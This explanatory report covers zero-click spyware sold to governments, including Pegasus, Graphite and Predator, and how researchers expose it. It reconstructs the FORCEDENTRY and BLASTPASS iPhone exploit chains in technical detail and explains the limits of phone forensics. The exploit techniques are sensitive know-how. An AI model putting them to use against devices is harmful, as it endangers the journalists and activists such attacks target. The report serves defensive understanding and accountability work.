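# Zero-click phone spyware against high-value people, and how it is exposed

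## Phones, spyware companies and the people they target

Zero-click spyware is software that takes over a phone without its owner having to do anything, such as open a link, accept a file or answer a call. Private companies develop it and sell it to governments, which is why researchers call it mercenary spyware. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Investigators have found such programs on the phones of journalists, activists, diplomats and ministers. In October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding such a program on the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests.

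### What an attacker gets from a phone

Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Anyone who intercepts a message in transit can't read it. But a program inside either phone can copy the message without breaking the encryption, because the text is readable before the app encrypts it and after the app decrypts it.

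Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes how Pegasus recorded WhatsApp and Viber calls on an iPhone. The spyware inserted code into both apps and started recording when a call began. It also gathered text messages, calendar entries, contacts, saved passwords and data from apps such as Gmail, Telegram and WeChat. It could track the owner's movements and use the camera and microphone. According to what appears to be NSO's product documentation, leaked in 2015, Pegasus turned on the microphone to listen to a room only while the phone was idle with its screen off, when the owner was least likely to notice.

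A hacked phone can also give an attacker access to the owner's other accounts. Many services confirm a login by texting the owner a code, and an implant (the spying program that the attack leaves behind) can read that code if it can read text messages. A copied session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in, can let an attacker into an account without a password or code. The Windows spyware described in Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) stole cookies and passwords from five browsers and could send messages from the victim's logged-in accounts. One infected device can also expose confidential information from the owner's institution. Stelios Kouloglou was a member of the European Parliament's committee on spyware abuses when an operator of Pegasus hacked his phone, and Citizen Lab concluded that the attackers could have had access to the committee's confidential documents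 and deliberations.

Some products collect less data. Graphite, made by the Israeli company Paragon, reportedly targets only the messaging apps on a phone, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Access to those apps can still expose a journalist's sources.

### One message, layer by layer

An attacker might send a picture to someone's phone through a messaging app. Before the owner sees it, the app opens the file to draw a preview. If the code that reads pictures has a flaw, a deliberately malformed file can make it write data to the wrong place in memory, and the attacker can arrange that data so that the phone runs it as instructions. Code or data that takes advantage of a flaw in this way is called an exploit.

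The attacker's code is now running, but inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a faulty program away from the rest of the device. To get out, the attacker needs another exploit, often against the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can do. Phones load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so the attacker may need another flaw to find it. After taking control of the kernel, the attacker can switch off the check that blocks unapproved software and install the implant. This sequence is called an exploit chain. Each exploit removes one layer of protection, and if any exploit fails, the attack normally stops.

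This was a zero-click attack because the owner did nothing. If the owner had needed to open a link in the message, it would have been a one-click attack. The two types differ in how the spyware gets onto the phone, but everything after that can be identical.

The first iPhone exploit chain that researchers captured in use against a target needed one click. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab without tapping the link. When the researchers opened it on a test iPhone, the browser showed a blank page for about ten seconds and then closed. In the background, the chain they named Trident had used a flaw in the browser engine to run code, a second flaw to locate the kernel and a third to take it over. It then installed Pegasus, which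 disabled Apple's automatic updates and ran the exploits again at every restart.

NSO was already offering a zero-click method at the time. The leaked documentation, apparently from 2013, describes a special kind of text message that made a phone open the attacker's link by itself. By 2016, many newer phones had begun to ignore or restrict these messages. Later Pegasus attacks used WhatsApp's calling feature and Apple's iMessage, according to The Indian Express. Citizen Lab recovered one of the iMessage exploits, FORCEDENTRY, from an activist's phone in 2021.

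Online advertising is the newest route for zero-click spyware that researchers have documented. In October 2026 Citizen Lab and the security company Confiant reported that an Israeli advertising firm, Discover-Tech, had delivered spyware through adverts that infected a device as soon as they loaded, which they called AdFection. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* refers to infected phones, but Cadena 3's *Gobiernos utilizan anuncios online para hackear dispositivos con spyware de 'cero clic'* reports that at least 45 devices were infected, all of them Windows computers at the news network Al Jazeera. The case therefore proves that adverts can carry a zero-click attack, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has taken over a phone that way.

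A flaw that attackers use before the maker has released a fix is a zero-day. After the fix it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use on devices that have not been updated. An exploit is burned once defenders have found it and the maker has fixed the flaw, because it then fails on updated devices. Losing an exploit this way is expensive. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a robust Chrome exploit with a sandbox escape at $100,000 to $300,000, and notes that in 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium offered millions for a complete zero-click chain against a phone.

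An exploit can still do harm after it is discovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports an infection across December 2025 and January 2026 through an iMessage flaw that Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed by April 2025. If that is right, the exploit was still useful to attackers eight months after the fix. Other attackers can also reuse old exploits. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, described attacks through Mongolian government websites in which Google suspects that APT29, a hacking group backed by Russia, used the same exploits as two spyware companies.

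### The companies and their customers

Four spyware vendors appear repeatedly in the public record. NSO Group, founded in 2010, is the most heavily documented. It says it sells only to government agencies, for use against serious crime and terrorism, according to KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2021. NSO now has American owners and is trying to get off that list, according to Digi24's *Scandal de spionaj în Serbia*.

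Paragon has presented itself as the respectable alternative. Its founders in 2019 included Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, and Ehud Schneorson, who once commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit. A senior executive told Forbes in 2021 that authoritarian governments would never be customers. In December 2024 an American parent company took over all the shares, reportedly for $500 million with up to $400 million more to follow. Citizen Lab traced servers to suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. It did not find Italy, which admits to being a customer, so such lists can be incomplete. Paragon's spyware, Graphite, has reached civil society even in a democracy. The people in Italy whom WhatsApp warned about it included the editor of a news site and two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea.

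Intellexa, an alliance of several European companies, sells the spyware Predator. Amnesty International's *The Predator Files* describes sales to states that used it against activists, journalists, academics and politicians. The United States has sanctioned Intellexa and its senior executives, with little visible effect on Predator. Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026) documents the first known Predator case in Angola and finds that the system remained in operation until 2025.

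Candiru, set up in Tel Aviv in 2014, has changed its registered name repeatedly. The American investment firm Integrity Partners bought it in 2025 and renamed it Integrity Labs, according to Newsbeast's *Πώς λειτουργούσε το ισραηλινό λογισμικό κατασκοπείας που μόλυνε εκατομμύρια συσκευές*. A leaked Candiru proposal offered unlimited infection attempts for €16 million, but the customer could watch only ten devices at a time. Another €1.5 million bought 15 more devices and one more country. The first ten places cost €1.6 million each and the next 15 about €100,000 each. Because a customer can switch targets, the size of a licence indicates how many people it can watch at once but very little about how many it has watched over a year.

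The same proposal ruled out operations in the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran, and NSO had given the same list. But Citizen Lab points out that Microsoft found Candiru victims in Iran, so a contractual ban is of limited reassurance to a potential target.

According to the leaked documentation, NSO's system is designed so that the government customer runs the operation from servers on its own premises, and the stolen data travels there through a chain of relays that hides which government receives it. This is one reason why investigators can often name the spyware but not the customer. Amnesty International could not identify the customer behind the Angolan attacks. In Serbia, suspicion fell on the authorities because the targets were critics of the government, but the authorities deny involvement, and Digi24 reports no proof that they ran the Pegasus attack on the student.

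### The investigators

Citizen Lab examines phones and maps the servers that spyware companies use. Amnesty International's Security Lab does similar work and has checked leaked company files for journalists. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a helpline for people who suspect an attack. Local groups such as Serbia's SHARE Foundation often find the victims first.

Unlike these groups, technology companies can see activity across millions of accounts and fix the flaws that spyware exploits. Apple, Google and WhatsApp send warnings, called threat notifications, to users they believe have been targeted with spyware. Apple also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers have used to break in. Google's Threat Analysis Group looks for exploits that attackers are already using, and Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) calls spyware sellers commercial surveillance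 vendors. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has sued NSO, so its public statements about NSO come from a party to a lawsuit.

The Paragon investigation shows how much Citizen Lab and Meta depend on each other. It began in 2024 with a tip about a single web domain. Citizen Lab found a pattern in the certificates on that domain's server, used it to find the rest of the network and passed the details to Meta. WhatsApp then identified and blocked a zero-click exploit, which might have kept working for much longer without the tip. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp sent warnings to about 90 account holders. Several of those people in Italy handed over their Android phones, and Citizen Lab found traces that it attributes to Paragon's Graphite spyware on two of the three phones it describes.

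### From 2016 to the autumn of 2026

The public record of captured iPhone chains begins with the text messages sent to Mansoor in August 2016. In 2019 NSO's customers used a flaw in WhatsApp against about 1,400 devices, leading to a six-year lawsuit. In 2021 an international media consortium reported on the use of Pegasus against hundreds of people, Citizen Lab published its findings on Candiru, and the US government blacklisted NSO and Candiru. The Predator Files came out in October 2023, and WhatsApp issued its warnings about Paragon in January 2025. Later in 2025 an American court permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. That December a further leak, which Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses, exposed Intellexa's internal operations. In 2026 a Greek court convicted executives of a spyware company, the first criminal conviction of its kind according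 to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026). *Fighting Spyware* also announced in June that WhatsApp had caught new one-click attempts linked to NSO and was asking the court to hold the company in contempt. In August Apple sent warnings to people in 110 countries. Citizen Lab confirmed the infection of the Serbian student on 2 September, published the AdFection findings on 15 October and named the Belgrade rector on 19 October.

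Press accounts of these attacks often confuse targeting with infection. KSAT wrote that attackers had infected the phones of at least 14 Serbian activists and students. The Times of Israel's *Serbian opposition figure targeted with Israeli-made spyware, research group says* makes the narrower and better-supported claim that at least 14 people were targeted and that investigators had confirmed Pegasus on at least one device.

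### Two questions for the evidence

The risk to anyone with a phone worth attacking depends partly on how long an exploit chain lasts before defenders find it. If chains survive for years, customers can use them freely, and installing every update gives little protection against the newest ones. If defenders find them within weeks, each use risks a costly asset, so attackers have to choose targets carefully. The sellers act as if discovery were expensive. According to the leaked documentation, Pegasus could delete itself when exposure looked likely, and NSO would rather lose an infected phone than let the target suspect anything. That secrecy also makes it hard to determine how long chains last, because outsiders can measure the lifetimes only of those that were caught.

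People who work at AI laboratories could also be targets. Some of them can reach model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Their personal phones may hold login codes and conversations with colleagues, and employers usually have little control over those phones. There are hints of interest in the wider industry. ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, lists staff of the chip companies Nvidia and Arm among the people at whom Discover-Tech aimed its adverts. But ConsumerAffairs' *Some internet ads aren't just annoying* notes that the researchers did not establish that all the devices the adverts reached were infected. A state that wanted model weights might rely on a top-tier agency instead of a vendor, meaning an intelligence service that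 can find, build and run its own exploit chains. It is an open question how much the exposure of Pegasus and its competitors can reveal about such an attacker.

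## How a zero-click attack works, from captured exploits

A captured exploit is the most direct evidence of how spyware gets into a phone. Outsiders have studied two of NSO Group's iPhone exploits in detail: FORCEDENTRY, captured in 2021, and BLASTPASS, captured in 2023. Apple has since fixed the flaws behind both. Beer and Groß (2022) reconstructed FORCEDENTRY from its files while working on Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software. Beer did the same for BLASTPASS in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (March 2025).

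### Why attackers go through messages

A phone has to read an incoming message before showing it, even if nobody is looking at the screen. Programmers call the code that reads incoming data a parser, or a decoder if the data is a compressed picture or sound. Anyone who knows the phone's number can send it a message, so a stranger can choose what that code reads.

Silvanovich (2019) searched the iPhone for code that strangers could reach in this way. She examined the code for text messages, picture messages, voicemail, email and iMessage, and reported ten flaws. Most were in iMessage, and none were in the code for ordinary text and picture messages.

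Silvanovich's work on voicemail shows how old code can become exposed to attackers. An iPhone fetches voicemail from a server run by the mobile carrier, which sends the phone the server's address in a specially formatted text message. Silvanovich sent a test phone one of these messages with the address of a server she controlled, although some carriers' networks would have blocked this. The phone then read the server's replies with the same code it used for email. Email users normally choose a server they trust, so that code had probably had little testing against a hostile one.

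iMessage had a larger problem. Its messages could carry packaged pieces of program data, which the phone unpacked on arrival. Where the phone expected a web address, a sender could substitute many related kinds of data, each with its own unpacking code. The choice grew with every software library the receiving program loaded. Silvanovich concluded that most of the exposed code played no part in normal use and did nothing for users. Groß (2020) then built a zero-click attack on the iPhone from just one of the iMessage flaws this research had found.

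The same thing has since happened on Android. Google Messages now transcribes audio messages as they arrive, so Google Project Zero (2026) counts audio decoders among the code that a zero-click attack can reach on most Android phones. One is a Dolby decoder for formats used mainly in film and television. In a later part of the same series, Google Project Zero (2026) points out that Android phones can't record in those formats, so hardly any genuine message needs the decoder.

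Attackers usually get in through messaging apps, but other software also handles data from strangers automatically. 9to5Mac's *Report reveals details about iOS 14 exploit, spyware, and the mysterious group* (2023) describes how QuaDream, a less visible competitor of NSO, used calendar invitations with past dates, which iOS 14 added to the calendar without a prompt or notification. ITPro reports that the AdFection adverts carried malicious code for the browser or app to run.

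### How Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined the iPhone of an anonymous Saudi activist and found that Pegasus had infected it. The researchers obtained a backup of the phone but did not yet recognise the exploit inside it. In August, according to The Record's *Bahraini activists targeted with new iOS zero-click exploit*, Citizen Lab reported a new exploit, which it named FORCEDENTRY, that attackers had used against several Bahraini activists.

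The researchers then went back to the Saudi activist's backup. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) describes 31 files with names ending in ".gif" that had reached the phone immediately before the infection. Twenty-seven were actually copies of one tiny Photoshop file, and each had crashed the program that prepares pictures for iMessage. The other four were PDFs. These formats matched two types of crash that the researchers had seen on another phone during a Pegasus attack, so they suspected they had found parts of the FORCEDENTRY exploit. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Six days later Apple confirmed the flaw and released a fix.

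The files could easily have been lost. Beer and Groß found that the exploit searched a temporary folder for the file that delivered it, then deleted that file. Citizen Lab recovered its copies from the message attachments folder, which the clean-up had apparently missed.

### FORCEDENTRY: a computer made of drawing commands

Apple wanted animated GIFs in iMessage to repeat endlessly, so iMessage made an altered copy of every arriving file whose name ended in ".gif". Beer and Groß found that the copying code also opened and redrew the picture, and that it detected the format from the file's contents and ignored the name. If a sender gave a PDF a name ending in ".gif", the phone opened it as a PDF. Strangers could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders outside BlastDoor, the strict sandbox Apple had built for iMessage.

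NSO's PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s that compresses black-and-white scans. When a letter such as "e" appears many times on a page, JBIG2 can store one picture of it and a list of the places where it belongs. Printed copies of the same letter differ slightly, so the file can also store corrections, which the decoder applies by combining pixels with simple logical operations.

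Before it draws the page, the decoder counts these small pictures to work out how much memory to reserve. It keeps the total in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to about 4.3 billion. Above that, the total starts again from zero, which programmers call an integer overflow. In an 8-bit counter, for example, the highest value is 255, so adding 200 and 100 gives 44 instead of 300. A program that relies on that total reserves room for 44 items and then tries to store 300.

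NSO's file caused such an overflow deliberately. Normally, the decoder would have tried to write more than 32 gigabytes past the end of its reserved memory and crashed. The attackers prevented this by arranging the memory so that the first stray writes damaged the list the decoder was working through, which made it stop writing. The stray writes also changed the recorded height of the page to a huge number. The decoder then accepted drawing commands for positions far outside the real page, which let the attackers read and change other parts of the program's memory.

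NSO still had to calculate which parts to change, because iPhones load code at unpredictable addresses. Attackers who exploit a browser can do this arithmetic with a script on a web page. JBIG2 has no scripts, and the decoder goes through the commands only once, so NSO did the arithmetic with the logical operations meant for correcting letters.

A black pixel can stand for 1 and a white pixel for 0. The XOR operation on two pixels gives 1 only if they differ, and the AND operation gives 1 only if both are 1. A logic gate is a device that performs one such operation. One XOR gate and one AND gate are enough to add two single-digit binary numbers.

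| Numbers to add | AND (twos column) | XOR (ones column) | Result in binary | Result in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

When the inputs are 1 and 1, the XOR gate gives 0 because they are the same, and the AND gate gives 1 because both are 1. The AND gate's output is the carry, so the result is 10, which is two in binary. A person adding 5 and 5 does the same thing, writing 0 and carrying 1. For longer numbers, each column must also add the digit carried from the column before. The textbook design for this uses two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Sixty-four of these columns can add two 64-bit numbers, the size an iPhone uses for memory addresses.

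The same operations are enough to build a computer. XOR with 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Adding that step after an AND gate makes a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. NSO's file used more than 70,000 drawing commands to form a small computer with a 64-bit adder, a circuit for comparing numbers and registers to hold them. This computer could search the phone's memory and calculate addresses while the phone was decoding a single picture.

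The computer's only task was to make the phone run an expression hidden in the image data. The expression was written in a small language that Apple's software includes for filtering lists, for example to pick out every name that begins with "t". Before 2007 the language offered five extra functions, such as sum and average, but Apple then extended it so that an expression could call functions from elsewhere in the system. The attackers could therefore write their next steps in Apple's language, without having to get the phone to accept their own program.

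The hidden expression deleted the delivery file and then sent another to the program that handles incoming text messages, which was outside the picture program's sandbox. To guard against this, Apple kept expressions from other programs disabled until the receiving code approved them, but the attackers found an Apple component that approved expressions without checking them. The new expression sent the phone's exact model and software version to a server, downloaded an encrypted next stage and ran it. Beer and Groß could not follow the attack further. They noted that the escape from the sandbox corrupted no memory, so newer protections against memory errors would not have stopped it.

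### BLASTPASS: four bytes in the wrong place

Citizen Lab found BLASTPASS while checking the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. Its report, *BLASTPASS* (2023), said that the attackers had sent malicious images inside PassKit attachments, the files that hold tickets and cards for Apple's Wallet app. Within weeks, other researchers had explained the flaw in the image decoder but could not work out how anyone had turned it into a zero-click attack. That November, Amnesty International's Security Lab helped Beer obtain samples and crash logs from failed attempts.

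The flaw was in the decoder for WebP, an image format from 2010. WebP saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones, as Morse code does with letters. The file lists only the lengths of the codes, and the decoder builds a lookup table from them. The decoder reserved enough memory for any valid list, but it built the table before checking that the list was valid, so an invalid list could make it write past the end of that memory.

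In this overrun, the decoder wrote only four bytes, and the attackers had very little control over their value. The decoder then detected the error and stopped reading the image, so the attackers got only that one write. In FORCEDENTRY, by contrast, the attackers could follow the initial error with thousands of further commands.

The attackers chose where those four bytes landed. A phone's memory manager divides memory into blocks and records how long each block is. The attackers placed the lookup table directly in front of some of these records, so the stray bytes changed the recorded length of one block from 3 units to 39. When the phone released that block, the memory manager marked all 39 units as free, including blocks that were still in use.

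A Wallet pass can contain several pictures, which the phone draws in sequence. A small TIFF image followed the WebP image, and the phone put some of its data in the memory it had wrongly marked as free. This overwrote part of an address that the program still needed, so that the address pointed to a fake object the attackers had placed in memory. When the phone tried to dispose of that object, it called functions the attackers had chosen.

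For this to work, the right blocks of memory had to be next to each other. The WebP file was 5.5 megabytes, but the image data took up only about one kilobyte. Nearly all the rest was in a field where camera makers can store notes. Reading that field made the phone reserve memory almost half a million times, in sizes that put those blocks side by side.

The attackers also had to get around a protection called pointer authentication. Newer iPhones attach a cryptographic signature to the addresses of functions, so an attacker can't simply substitute another address. BLASTPASS used addresses that already had valid signatures. The iPhone's software contained many tables of signed addresses, but the addresses of the tables themselves had no signature, so the attackers switched from one table to another to string together the functions they needed.

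### Similar openings, different methods

In both attacks, a misleading file name sent an image to a decoder that should not have received it. FORCEDENTRY disguised a PDF as a GIF, and BLASTPASS disguised a WebP as a PNG. The problem was not limited to old formats. Scanner makers used JBIG2 when storage and bandwidth were scarce, and it is now uncommon, but Beer describes WebP as relatively modern. In both cases, iMessage opened a format it had no need to accept there, before showing anything to the owner.

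The two exploits dealt with address randomisation differently. FORCEDENTRY calculated the addresses it needed on the phone, using a computer improvised from drawing commands. BLASTPASS didn't need such a computer because its file already contained the correct addresses, which Beer confirmed by comparing the file with the memory layout recorded in the crash logs. The attackers must therefore have learned that phone's layout beforehand. Beer's working theory is that they got it through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, because investigators had seen a lot of HomeKit traffic in related cases.

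Both attacks also had to get out of a sandbox. FORCEDENTRY carried the instructions for its escape in the image file, where Beer and Groß could read them. But NSO encrypted the next stage of BLASTPASS, and the key came in a separate iMessage. The exploit took control of the phone's incoming messages and waited for the one with the key. Beer and Matthias Frielingsdorf of the security company iVerify never recovered that message, so they could not read the encrypted stage. They think it very likely contained the sandbox escape.

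### What a captured exploit can prove

Captured code gives the phone's maker a specific flaw to fix. The FORCEDENTRY files also exposed weaknesses around the flaw. Apple later restricted its filtering language, moved GIF processing into BlastDoor and reduced the number of image formats that strangers could reach. By contrast, Marczak and colleagues knew of nobody who had publicly identified the flaw behind KISMET, the iMessage exploit that NSO used in 2020, and could only suspect that Apple's later changes had blocked it.

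Researchers can also use a sample to establish how an attack works, although the file alone may not be enough. Beer first expected BLASTPASS to contain another computer like FORCEDENTRY's, but he was wrong. He later thought the pixels of the TIFF were essential, until he replaced them with meaningless data and the exploit still worked. He confirmed much of his explanation on an iPhone Frielingsdorf had lent him, which ran the same software version as the victim's. On that phone, he reproduced the attack up to the point where the phone tried to dispose of the fake object.

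The FORCEDENTRY code is also strong evidence of what NSO could do in 2021. Beer and Groß called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and thought NSO's products rivalled abilities that people had previously attributed to only a handful of states. But an attacker may not need to be that ingenious. BLASTPASS relied on well-known techniques, some of which NSO had apparently used for years.

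Google Project Zero's own attack on an Android phone suggests that a zero-click chain can take little work to build. Its researchers needed only two flaws, a Dolby flaw and a kernel flaw, to go from an audio message to control of the kernel on a Pixel 9. They found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation, and spent eight person-weeks exploiting it. They found the kernel flaw in less than one day, with a tool that had taken about four weeks to build, and spent three weeks on a basic exploit for it. Project Zero concluded that a well-resourced attacker could almost certainly find the flaws for such a chain in a matter of person-weeks.

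That estimate comes from some of the most experienced people in the field. Their work was also easier because two of the Pixel's protections did not work as documented. The researchers think one would have added at least a month of work and the other about six weeks. A spyware company would also have to make its exploit reliable across many phone models. Even so, the estimate weakens the idea that only a few states could build a zero-click chain.

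Researchers can learn much less from captured code about how many people were attacked. The Saudi activist's phone alone held 31 files from the FORCEDENTRY attack, so the number of files does not show the number of victims. BLASTPASS was found on one person's phone in Washington, but the crash logs that Beer received in late 2024 included records from devices attacked in November 2023, two months after the fix. The attackers therefore probably targeted other people too, but the samples do not show how many.

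The code does not identify the customer either. Even the link to NSO depended on traces the spyware left on the phone. Marczak and colleagues found that the spyware had deleted some entries from a log of data use but left others that referred to them, a mistake they had seen only with Pegasus. It had also used a process name that they knew from a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist and had never published. These traces point to NSO as the maker, but they do not show which government used the spyware against the Saudi activist, or whether the same government attacked the Bahrainis.

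Researchers also can't tell from a captured exploit whether its maker, or another company, has something better. According to 9to5Mac, QuaDream's calendar attack was probably in use from January to November 2021. NSO was using FORCEDENTRY for much of that time. Even a complete understanding of FORCEDENTRY in September would not have revealed QuaDream's route into the same phones. Beer and Groß knew that NSO itself sold similar zero-click attacks for Android, but they had no samples and asked anyone who did to contact them.

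## What forensic examination of a phone can prove

Investigators rarely recover an exploit as complete as FORCEDENTRY. Usually they have only the records that a phone routinely keeps, such as which programs used the internet and which ones crashed. These can show that an attack took place, and sometimes that it succeeded and whose spyware it installed, but they seldom identify the government behind it.

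### From a backup to a timeline

An examination starts with a copy of the phone's data. For an iPhone, this is often an ordinary backup made on a computer. Investigators can learn more from a copy of the whole file system, but getting one may require a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on what software can read. Amnesty International could not jailbreak two of the iPhones it examined in 2021, so it relied on other diagnostic data.

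Amnesty's Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT) is an open-source program that automates much of the search. It decrypts the backup, extracts records from the phone's databases and logs, and arranges them by time. It then compares them with a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces of known spyware, such as a program's name or a server's address. Its developers intend it for investigators and advise worried owners to seek expert help instead of testing their own phones.

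Some of the most useful records are kept for routine purposes. An iPhone keeps a history of how much mobile data each program has used, and the name of a spyware program can appear there. When the phone shuts down, it logs any program that is still running after being told to stop, which can include spyware. Other files list message attachments or the web addresses a program contacted. Older versions of the iPhone's software also recorded when iMessage first contacted another Apple account, and investigators found attackers' accounts in those records.

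A single odd entry proves little, so investigators look for several that occur in the right order within a short time. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) gives the example of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist. Amnesty concluded that someone with equipment at the mobile operator, or with a fake phone mast, had redirected his browser to a hostile server while he was using the internet normally. His phone recorded this sequence on 11 February 2019:

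| Time | Record on the phone | Amnesty's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:45 | The browser saves data from an unfamiliar web address | The phone has reached a server that installs Pegasus |
| 14:45:54 | A settings file for crash reports changes | The attackers have probably stopped the phone from sending crash reports to Apple |
| 14:45:56 | A program called "bh" uses the network | The first part of the spyware is preparing the phone |
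| 14:46:23 | A program called "roleaboutd" appears | A later part of the spyware is running |

The same approach can tell a failed attack from a successful one. On 17 May 2021 an unfamiliar account contacted a Rwandan activist's iPhone through iMessage, and at least 20 attachment files appeared within minutes. Amnesty found no evidence that this attack worked. Another burst of files arrived on 23 June, and programs that handle iMessage crashed and restarted twice. Within a minute of the second crash, the phone had contacted a server and new files had appeared in its system folders, as in Amnesty's other Pegasus cases from that year.

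### How a trace leads to a company

Amnesty connected Radi's phone to NSO partly through the name of a program, "bh". The code of the Pegasus copy that Citizen Lab recovered from the 2016 attack on Ahmed Mansoor referred repeatedly to a component called "bh". The name had also appeared on the phone of another Moroccan, the activist Maati Monjib, just after visits to servers that installed Pegasus. Amnesty then noted which other programs started soon after "bh", and checked that recent iPhone software contained no genuine programs with the names it had found on Monjib's phone. It began to find the same names on phones around the world.

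This turns a few known traces into a long list, but an early mistake could spread. If investigators mistook a harmless program for spyware because of when it started, they might then add other harmless programs that ran alongside it. A false positive would probably be an obscure but legitimate program whose name is on the list, running on a phone that nobody had attacked. MVT can also flag a text message because it contains a known Pegasus link. That proves only that the link reached the phone, and a colleague might have forwarded it as a warning.

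Before publication, Amnesty and the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories asked Citizen Lab to test the method. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) reports that its researchers received backups of several phones, with no information about the owners, and confirmed Pegasus infections on four of the phones. They also compared 45 program names from Amnesty's draft with a list they had compiled themselves. Both lists included 28 of the names, and Citizen Lab had never seen any of the 45 in connection with a legitimate app.

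This is good evidence that Amnesty was not mistaking ordinary software for Pegasus. It also refutes the claim in NSO's product description that the spyware "leaves no traces whatsoever". But the two groups were not completely independent. They had exchanged lists of NSO's server names in July 2020, and both identified suspicious programs partly by checking whether the programs had contacted such servers. The review also gives no estimate of how many infections the method misses.

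### Why a clean result does not clear a phone

MVT's developers warn that published indicators are not enough to show that a phone is clean. Spyware companies can read the same lists and rename their programs to avoid detection. Investigators therefore keep some indicators to themselves, like the program name that helped Citizen Lab link FORCEDENTRY to NSO, but outsiders then have to take part of the finding on trust.

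Records also expire. An iPhone's browser usually loses its history after a few months, so the record of an attack may be gone by the time the target receives a warning and seeks help. Attackers also delete evidence, and Pegasus began removing entries from the data-use history in late 2019 or early 2020. Its incomplete deletions helped investigators identify it in the FORCEDENTRY case, but more thorough deletion would leave them less to find.

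A software update can remove a source of evidence. The list of iMessage contacts was critical to Amnesty's work in 2021, but MVT's documentation describes the file as empty or absent since iOS 14.7. Other records are incomplete by design. The data-use history, for example, omits programs that never used the network and does not measure Wi-Fi traffic.

Android phones are even harder to examine. Citizen Lab detects Graphite on Android mainly by searching the phone's logs for a trace it calls BIGPRETZEL. Android keeps these logs sporadically and may overwrite them, so Citizen Lab does not treat a missing trace as evidence that the phone wasn't infected.

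### Two journalists and one iMessage account

In its findings on Graphite, Paragon's spyware, Citizen Lab calls people "targeted" if a Paragon customer selected them for infection, and "infected" only if forensic evidence confirms that the attack succeeded. It treats the identity of the spyware as a separate question. It confirmed that the phone of David Yambio, who founded a refugee organisation, had been targeted, but it did not attribute the spyware to Paragon, even though Yambio was close to several people targeted with Graphite.

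The first confirmed Graphite attacks on iPhones came to light after Apple warned a group of users about advanced spyware on 29 April 2025. Two journalists in the group agreed to have their phones examined. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, published that June, concludes that Graphite infected the iPhone of one of them, identified only as a prominent European journalist, in January and early February 2025.

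The phone's logs contained a series of requests to a rented server. During the same period, that server matched a pattern that Citizen Lab had already linked to Paragon while mapping the company's network. An unfamiliar iMessage account, which the researchers named ATTACKER1, appeared in the logs at about the same time. They concluded that the attacker had used this account to deliver Paragon's Graphite spyware without any action by the journalist. Apple confirmed that the attack relied on a zero-day, CVE-2025-43200, and that iOS 18.3.1 blocked it. The journalist's phone had been running iOS 18.2.1.

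The other journalist was Ciro Pellegrino, who runs the Naples newsroom of the news site Fanpage.it. Citizen Lab found ATTACKER1 in his iPhone's logs too and classed the phone as targeted, but it did not report contact with a Paragon server or a successful infection. The Reuters Institute headline *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware* therefore overstates the evidence on Pellegrino.

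Citizen Lab concluded from the shared account that a single Paragon customer had targeted both journalists, because each customer of a spyware company normally has its own servers and accounts. This is a reasonable inference, but the logs do not identify the customer.

Apple's confirmation is important outside support because Apple could check the flaw in its own software, but it does not establish who made the spyware. Apple's warnings named no company, so the attribution to Paragon depends on the server link that Citizen Lab reported. Citizen Lab sent Paragon a summary of the findings before publication and received no response.

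### Francesco Cancellato's phone

In January 2025, WhatsApp warned Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato, that he had been targeted with Graphite, but by June Citizen Lab had still found no trace of it on his Android phone.

In a report that month, Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, acknowledged that the state had used Graphite against Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who founded a migrant rescue group. But it could not determine who had targeted Cancellato, and according to the Reuters Institute, it suggested that nothing confirmed his phone had been infected.

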